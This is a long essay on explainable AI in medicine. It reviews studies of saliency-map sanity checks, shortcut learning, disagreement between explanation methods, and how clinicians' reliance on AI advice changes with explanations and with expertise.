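A gradient describes how the score responds to small changes, so it can miss what produced the score. Suppose the score is the brightness of two pixels added together, up to a maximum of 1, and each pixel has a brightness of 0.8. Making either pixel slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so a gradient map leaves both blank even though they produced the whole score. A method called Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, brightens it in small steps up to the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way. It gives each pixel 0.5, and together these make up the full score of 1.

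Integrated Gradients also multiplies each pixel's total by its difference from the blank image. If the blank image is black, black pixels always score zero, and bright shapes can remain visible whatever the network has learned.

### Heat maps from networks that know nothing

A network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and made a new heat map at each stage. Replacing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that describes its learning should change.

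Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were random, as did maps that combined it with Grad-CAM. With Integrated Gradients, the ranking of pixels from those that most raised the score to those that most lowered it stopped resembling the original almost at once. But the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, so a person could easily have thought the map was still meaningful.

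In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training.

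Later researchers questioned how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. In its tasks, each image contained two objects, and only one determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation passed the tests on these tasks, so the paper concludes that the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, since methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights.

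Passing these tests is a low standard, because a map of random dots, redrawn each time, would also change when the weights changed. The tests can rule out an unsuitable method, but they can't establish that a particular red patch is the reason for a particular diagnosis.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data but is medically unrelated to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained models to do this. In one task, a network estimated age from X-rays of hands. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty, so the network learned to rely on the tag. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

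Heat maps marked the tag on X-rays that carried it, but on X-rays without the tag they did not clearly show that the network was faulty. They did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. They also marked the tag to some extent for normal networks that did not rely on it. Whether a red patch looks odd or sensible is therefore weak evidence of whether the network is faulty.

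The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had received no warning about shortcuts, the median answer for faulty models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have created some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had received a warning and used a method called TCAV. TCAV measures how much a chosen concept affects the output, so its users have to name the suspected shortcut first.

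*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a measure by which some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Even if it is right, a statistical difference between explanations is more useful to a developer than to a physician looking at a single explanation.

### When two explanations disagree

A physician normally sees one explanation, although another explanation method might have given different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

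The researchers measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose one method ranks white-cell count, fever and age as the top three inputs, and another ranks age, white-cell count and oxygen level. The lists share two of three inputs, so their feature agreement is 67%. No input has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is zero.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions, while the pixel rankings of two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed users pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses users either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

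Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. For the two pixels above, the gradient and Integrated Gradients give different scores, and both are correct because they measure different things. But heat maps rarely come with an explanation of what their scores measure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. That would reduce the visible conflict, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

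Explanations also differ between models that do the same job. Hildt describes three networks that sorted brain scans by degree of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME marked some brain regions for all three networks, but also different ones for each. A neurologist who saw the LIME map for only one network could mistake a quirk of that network for a fact about Alzheimer's disease.

### Whether clinicians can spot a faulty model

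Even a faithful explanation helps only if the user recognises what is wrong with it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part online. Their median age was 34.

Each clinician reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They had no AI for the first two patients. For the next six, they saw predictions from an AI model, which was a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with heat maps (226 people) or without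 them (231). According to The Hospitalist, the last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat map marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how this changed.

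| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one. The best estimate would undo about a fifth of the harm, while an improvement of 7.2 points would undo nearly two-thirds.

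The Hospitalist reports that the harm came mainly from lower specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. It also quotes Jabbour as saying that the team thought the faults in the heat maps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. This makes the result more troubling than if clinicians had missed a subtle shortcut. The fault in the heat map for the woman with heart failure would be much harder to see, because that map marks abnormal lung.

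The trial doesn't show why the heat maps failed. Some clinicians may not have known that a highlighted patch marks what influenced the model, and others may have thought the heat map was wrong rather than the prediction. Each saw a biased model's predictions for only three patients, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. An online survey also differs from a ward, where a physician can examine the patient again but has less time to study a heat map.

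A smaller experiment points the same way. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could easily be chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

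### What should reassure the user instead

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that explanations of single outputs offer false reassurance. A red patch on a heat map covers many details, and the physician can't tell whether the network responded to the shape of the haze or to a texture with no medical meaning. She tends to assume that the network used the same features she would have. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather have developers thoroughly test the model on patients from their own hospital and from others. Doctors already accept some drugs on this basis. Trials showed that paracetamol relieves pain, although researchers still only partly understand how.

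Validation can reveal faults that no single explanation shows. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* tested a pneumonia model on equal numbers of men and women and found that it was somewhat more accurate for men. A physician could not have learned this from one woman's heat map. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* argues that explanations also need validation, because a plausible one can make clinicians trust a wrong answer.

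But validation can't detect a shortcut that appears in both the training and test images. *Mask of Truth* notes that models relying on such shortcuts seem better than they are until someone tests them on outside data. Validation also can't identify which patient has received a wrong diagnosis. The argument of Ghassemi and colleagues is therefore more convincing as advice to a hospital choosing a decision aid than to a physician facing a doubtful output.

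If developers can predict where a model is likely to fail, the software could hide its output in those cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. For conditions that the model mostly got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Replacing these predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician recovered part of the loss. However, clinicians who saw the message more often failed to treat patients who needed it. The researchers chose which predictions to hide using confirmed diagnoses, which a decision aid in clinical use doesn't have.

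Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects post-hoc explanations for a different reason. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She recommends models that people can read directly. She disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful variables.

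The first SHAP example supports her. The model can be stated in one sentence: it gives 80% when a patient has both a high count and a fever, and 20% otherwise. A physician who read that sentence would know at once how to account for the steroids, whereas the two SHAP scores of 22.5 would be misleading. The apartment experiments showed that a readable model can still overload its users, but what they read describes the model accurately.

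Her case is harder to apply to X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing to a physician. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes some progress with an image classifier built so that people can see how each patch of the image contributes. The maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as they should. A physician would still have to work out what about a patch mattered.

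Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that developers can use them to find faults before a model reaches patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining how it worked revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death, which could mislead doctors if the pattern of visits changed. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* recounts that other researchers found models for detecting COVID-19 relied on markers, annotations and borders on the X-rays. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept using explanations to find such faults. In 2025 Hildt still described two opposed camps on whether medical AI needs explanations, but much of their dispute concerns explanations for clinicians, not for developers.

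Developers have time to examine thousands of heat maps and can follow up on what they find. The 2022 experiments suggest that they still need to suspect a particular shortcut, such as a hospital tag, and look at images that contain it. They can then test the suspicion without heat maps by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and counting how often the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

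## How far expertise protects against wrong advice

While developers can test a suspicion about a model on a thousand X-rays, a physician with one patient has to rely on what she already knows, such as how large a heart should be. If that knowledge protects her from wrong advice, explanations may be safe for experts even when they mislead other people.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, who judged skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The figures below come from the preprint. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports the same main figures from the journal version.

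Each participant judged 12 images with one of four displays. One display gave only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The others added a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. About half of the participants answered before seeing the advice and again after seeing it. The rest saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

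The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes text and images, rather than from the model that made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V each image and its diagnosis and prompted it to list reasons for that diagnosis. It had no access to the workings of the diagnostic model, and it wrote reasons for wrong diagnoses in the same way as for right ones.

### Lay people judging moles

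The lay people had to decide whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a type of skin cancer. For every participant, the AI was right about 10 images and wrong about 2. Its advice raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed with each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
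| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant on its own.

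In one case, the AI classified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma. Its written explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person had little reason to doubt the argument.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained over 11 points more from written explanations than from heat maps. This suggests that lay people did not judge the written explanations mainly by their medical quality.

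Lay people had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so the loss of 21.1 points and the gain of 13.4 can't be compared directly. If they got about 69.7% of each set of images right before the advice, they corrected about 44% of their wrong answers when advice with a written explanation was right (13.4 ÷ 30.3) and gave up about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong (21.1 ÷ 69.7). With the diagnosis alone, they corrected about 28% and gave up about 21%. Written explanations made lay people follow both right and wrong advice more often, but these rough figures don't show that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

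### Physicians with a harder task

The physicians had an average of six years' experience. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image, in order, without knowing the patient's history. Most of the images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), the rash pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease, or a lymphoma of the skin. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time.

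Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of the images, and one of their three diagnoses was correct for 16.1%. The AI's advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The next table shows the gains for each display, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Display | First diagnosis correct | Any of three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 (35.2 to 54.8) |
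| Heat map | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 (39.2 to 58.4) |
| Similar images | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 (33.3 to 54.3) |
| Written explanation | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 (27.5 to 46.3) |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the diagnosis alone. The evidence for this is weak. On first diagnoses, clinicians did 8.1 points worse with written explanations than with the diagnosis alone, but the confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. Digital Health Insights also notes that the difference was not significant. When the researchers counted all three diagnoses, clinicians scored highest with heat maps, though the intervals again overlap.

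Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge their own accuracy. With explanations, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49). Without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). A physician whose confidence matches her accuracy has a better idea of when to ask a colleague.

### How much wrong advice could take away

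When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". But only 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Suppose the physicians could not tell right advice from wrong at all. A rough calculation shows how far their accuracy would have fallen:

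1. The overall gain of 21.5 points came almost entirely from the 79% of images that the AI got right, so the gain on those images was about 27 points.
2. The physicians' own first diagnosis was wrong for 88.5% of images. They therefore replaced a wrong first diagnosis with right advice about 31% of the time (27 ÷ 88.5).
3. If they had also given up 31% of their right diagnoses when the advice was wrong, their accuracy on those images would have fallen by 0.31 × 11.5, or about 3.5 points.

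A fall of 3.5 points would be very hard to detect in this study. If lay people, who started at 69.7%, gave up right answers at the same rate, their score would fall by about 21 points, as it did with written explanations. The physicians may well have been more discerning than the lay people, but these two results aren't enough to show it.

The physicians also made very few decisions that could show whether wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer. Each physician saw about 2.5 images with wrong advice, and only about half of the physicians gave an answer before seeing the advice. If those answers were right for 11.5% of these images, there were only about 22 cases, spread over four displays, in which a physician could have switched from a right answer to the wrong advice. For the lay people, there were about 430. Both estimates assume that people found the images the AI got wrong as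 difficult as the others.

Accuracy also doesn't measure one form of overreliance that was possible in the physicians' task. Suppose a patient has a lymphoma of the skin, the physician first diagnoses psoriasis, and the AI suggests eczema. If the physician changes her diagnosis to eczema, she has accepted wrong advice, but her score stays at zero. The lay people had only two options, so they could not switch from one wrong answer to another.

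The physicians' caution also made them less accurate. After they saw the advice, their first diagnosis was right for about 33% of the images, but they would have been right for about 79% if they had simply copied the AI. Much of their apparent resistance to wrong advice could be reluctance to follow any advice. Listing the AI's suggestion second or third could still be sensible, because it leaves that diagnosis open to further testing.

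In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong advice could do more harm because the clinicians were usually right without AI. A biased model made them clearly less accurate. The task and the users were different, but the result shows that a medical qualification alone does not stop wrong advice from making clinicians miss answers they would otherwise get right.

### What the student comparison adds

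Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so the researchers also gave the physicians' task to medical students. They classed a participant as deferential if she was wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

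The comparison accounts for the difference in tasks, but it does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. A participant who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each image would get both of two images wrong 78% of the time, and all three of three images wrong 69% of the time. The researchers would then class her as deferential even though she never followed the advice. Students who know less dermatology are more likely to be classed this way, however they use the AI.

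The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential group started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%. The people who need help most may be the easiest to mislead, but anyone who starts with fewer right answers is also more likely to misjudge every image that the AI got wrong.

In the preprint's estimates, resilience does not rise steadily with experience, although *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI university article about the study, says that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The share of deferential participants was 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years' experience than among those with one to three years. Among those with more than 20 years, it was only 3.1 points lower than in the same comparison group, with an interval from 26.7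 lower to 20.5 higher.

Participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking also deferred to the aid less often. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a patch of mould doubles in size every day and takes 40 days to cover a loaf, it covers half the loaf on day 39, though the tempting answer is day 20. The result fits the idea that a habit of questioning one's first thought helps people catch errors, but other differences between participants could also explain the link.

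### Advice before or after a first answer

Showing the advice first increased the share of deferential participants in most groups. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. Xu and colleagues attribute the increases to anchoring on the AI's suggestion.

That 19-point rise is the study's clearest sign that physicians' resilience may depend on thinking about the case first, but the estimate is imprecise. Each of the eight combinations of display and order contained about 19 physicians, so the rise corresponds to three or four people. A difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of roughly 15 points.

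Showing the AI first rather than asking for an answer first made no clear difference to final accuracy. The estimated difference after both rounds was 0.5 points for lay people (interval −1.7 to 2.6) and −2.0 for physicians (−9.1 to 5.0). The preprint calls the increase in deference "clear evidence" for asking physicians to answer first, which is too strong. Spillner and colleagues also found no evidence that answering first reduced overreliance, although their participants were not physicians.

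### Sixty patients with a misleading label

Physicians might learn that an AI is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave them this opportunity in two experiments, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. The AI provided labels without reasons, so the study did not test explanations.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In fact, the drug was equally effective in both groups, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it.

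The physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients with the high label and 55.7% of those with the low label. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the high group and 51.0 for the low group. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%.

The physicians' own choices helped make the label look correct. At these average rates, a physician treats about 27 of the 30 patients with the high label and sees about 19 recover. She treats about 17 of those with the low label and sees about 14 recover. The label seems right if she compares total recoveries, but the totals differ only because she treated more of the patients with the high label. To find the error, she would have to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients, and only about three patients with the high label are untreated.

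The wrong label would also have harmed real patients. The drug raised each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so treating about ten fewer patients in the low group meant about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, the physicians failed to realise that the drug did nothing for anyone.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, and the physicians' general medical experience evidently did not remove it. Neither the physicians' attitudes towards AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was made a clear difference to how often they gave the drug.

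The experiment deliberately gave physicians only the label and the outcomes. They could not judge whether the classification made biological sense, because the disease was invented, and they had no information about the patients' histories. A specialist treating a familiar disease might have noticed the error. But decision aids are most attractive for new drugs and unfamiliar conditions, where a physician's existing knowledge may be of little use.

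### More experience and more agreement

In a small Italian study, more experienced clinicians agreed with the AI more often. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten specialists in emergency medicine or infectious diseases to assess ten real patients each with COVID-19. The clinicians saw predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed, along with three kinds of explanation, including SHAP. The predictions were wrong for five of each clinician's ten patients.

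On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the ten predictions, half of which were wrong. They therefore accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five wrong predictions, or 72%, even though they knew that some were wrong. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience, especially among the infectious disease specialists. Three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80% of the predictions, while the two who were sceptical of AI agreed with 90%.

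With only ten participants, these patterns are tentative. The clinicians did not give an answer before seeing the predictions, so some may have reached the same conclusion as the prediction on their own. The researchers also showed the five correct predictions first, which may have built trust before the errors began. They counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, but in some borderline cases a good clinician could reasonably have disagreed with the hospital.

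The result still doesn't fit easily with the idea that experience steadily makes people more resistant to AI. Experienced clinicians also finished the survey faster. They may have recognised familiar cases quickly and been right to agree, or they may have given the wrong predictions less thought. Recording clinicians' answers before they saw the AI's predictions would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

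### Which kind of expertise helps

Skill at the particular task is the best-supported protection against wrong advice, but it is not the same as a professional qualification. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, how well people and AI performed together depended on whether the people were better than the AI at the task, but not on whether they were experts. A family doctor who correctly identifies one rash in nine from a photograph is a medical expert with little skill at that task.

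Explanations can help skilled specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they recognised. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists and worsened those of 20. The overall gain doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice or followed more right advice.

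Knowledge of the system is a promising protection against wrong advice, but much less evidence supports it. The three Italian clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed with it less, but Ehsan and colleagues found that people with training in AI also put unwarranted faith in numbers. Knowing where a particular aid fails should be more useful than knowing about AI in general. A physician who knows that an aid often mistakes heart failure for pneumonia has a reason to look at the heart, regardless of what the heat map marks.

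The experiment with the invented disease shows that physicians may not acquire this knowledge simply by using an aid. *Do as AI say*, a study in which physicians' decisions varied with the advice they received, suggests showing users test cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, but leaves open what such training should look like. The study used only eight cases, and its participants were mostly less experienced physicians, so it provides little evidence about how well long practice protects against wrong advice.

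A prior opinion gives a physician something to compare with the advice. Zewe quotes the skin study's lead author as saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against her own training. But the physicians in that study were usually wrong before they saw the advice. Forming an opinion first can protect a right answer or make a physician cling to a wrong one, so how much it helps depends on the physician's skill.

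## What professionals need that explanations leave out

A physician's skill can protect her from wrong advice only if she can apply it to what the software shows. Suppose the decision aid for the woman with the hazy lung lists white-cell count, age and temperature as its main reasons, with a score for each. The physician wants to know what is causing the haze, whether the woman has had heart trouble before, and which test or treatment should come next. The list includes none of this, even if it describes the model's calculation perfectly.

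### Statistical weight and medical reasons

A feature attribution shows how far each input moved the model's estimate, while a clinician usually thinks about what causes what. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) write that models typically link data to predictions through correlations, but people tend to understand science through cause and effect.

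If doctors at one hospital order a lactate test mainly for patients who already look very ill, a model trained on the hospital's records could learn that patients without a lactate result are less likely to die. An attribution chart would correctly show the missing result lowering a patient's predicted risk, although skipping the test doesn't protect the patient. A doctor could mistake the chart for medical advice, or dismiss it as nonsense even though it describes the model accurately.

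An attribution also covers only the inputs the model has. If the woman's earlier heart failure appears only in an old letter that the software never processed, it can't be on the list.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were more interested in how to act on an output within their existing work than in technical transparency, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. The information clinicians wanted also varied with their role and the clinical situation, so a single explanation display may not suit everyone in a hospital. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty and errors, and an on-screen explanation could not provide that support.

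A sample of eight clinicians is too small to show how common these views are. But Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, reached a similar conclusion from a review of research in several fields. She found that experts reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task, and that the software often fits badly into how they work.

### Doses for patients with sepsis

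In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested attributions on doctors who treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors give these patients fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree widely about the doses. The researchers' own system, the AI Clinician, learned to suggest doses from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients.

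The 86 intensive care doctors in the experiment had a median of 11 years' experience. Each prescribed both treatments for 16 of 24 patients described on a computer. For some patients, the doctor saw only the case. For others, the doctor also saw the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple chart of the most important inputs. The table shows how far each addition shifted prescriptions from those of doctors who saw only the case.

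| What doctors also saw | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's doses had a statistically significant effect with or without the explanation, while other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient in every condition.

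A shift can be in either direction, so it isn't necessarily an improvement. Because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, the experiment can't show whether doctors followed good advice or bad. It does show that the explanation had little influence, helpful or harmful.

The doctors didn't find the explanations very useful either. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated their usefulness 2.22 and senior doctors rated it 1.97. These ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor followed the explained advice.

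Several doctors commented that the inputs listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible, which may be why the explanations had so little effect. Nagendran and colleagues also offer other possible reasons. The AI's numbers alone may have already moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go. Doctors making one demanding decision after another may also have formed an early habit of using the explanation or ignoring it.

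### Familiar reasons and strange ones

The doctors' comments point to a dilemma for designers. Machine learning is appealing partly because it can find patterns that clinicians don't see. But if clinicians judge an explanation by whether it is physiologically plausible, as Nagendran and colleagues point out, an explanation based on such a pattern probably won't persuade them.

Professionals welcome a familiar reason more than an unfamiliar one, but they learn less from it. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, professionals who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One clinician expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most, and said of the chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The match may have reassured the clinician, but it provided no new medical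 knowledge.

Sensible-looking reasons may be weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aid diagnoses 100 patients and gets 82 of them right. Its reasons look sensible for 95% of the right diagnoses and 80% of the wrong ones.

| Reasons look | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Chance that the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 78 | 14 | 84% |
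| Odd | 4 | 4 | 53% |

Sensible reasons raise the physician's confidence in a diagnosis only from 82% to 84%. Odd reasons should lower it much more, to about 50%, so if she rejected every diagnosis with odd reasons, she would discard about as many right ones as wrong ones. She would also catch only 4 of the 18 wrong diagnoses.

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds for showing practitioners reasons they might not expect. Practitioners who understand how a model arrives at a recommendation can consider whether to keep or change their own judgment, and may improve their practice as a result. On this view, the most valuable explanations may be those that differ from a physician's beliefs, because she could learn from them.

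An unfamiliar reason may reflect a real medical pattern, a shortcut the model learned, or an explanation that doesn't match how the model works. One patient's chart looks the same in all three cases, and telling them apart usually takes data on many patients. Clinicians can therefore probably question a model more easily when they meet to review it than at the bedside of a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

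### Where intensive care doctors looked

A follow-up study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), examined whether doctors turn to explanations when advice is dangerous. Nineteen intensive care physicians, who averaged 3.6 years' experience in the specialty, wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation room. The room had a mannequin as the patient, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse.

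Each physician assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, which the researchers had invented and made either safe or unsafe. The screen also showed four explanations at once: examples from the training data, a comparison of how well different treatments were predicted to work, information about mortality, and the importance of each input. The physician could then change the doses.

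| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| An explanation | 75 | 94 |

Physicians looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, and the researchers attribute almost all of the increase to physicians looking at the recommendation itself. They found no clear increase in how much physicians looked at the explanations, and they conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect physicians from unsafe advice.

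That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. If the second row is an average per explanation, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, roughly 30%. The researchers also calculated that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference in attention to the explanations.

The doses don't show whether the explanations prevented unsafe choices. Physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute, but from safe ones by only 0.04. Their fluid doses were about as far from unsafe recommendations as from safe ones (155 and 171 ml per hour). How far a physician ends up from a recommendation also depends partly on how far away she started. More importantly, every physician saw all four explanations, so nobody knows what they would have prescribed without them.

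Physicians may have recognised some unsafe doses from the numbers. An experienced doctor can see that a dose is dangerous without knowing which inputs produced it. She would then focus on the dose and the patient, as the physicians here seem to have done.

The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, far more favourably than the doctors in the first experiment did. But their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

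### Patients with cancer and COVID-19

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) found both problems with explanations and some possible benefits. They tested CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. It scores each patient from 0 to 3 and recommends admission for scores above 1.

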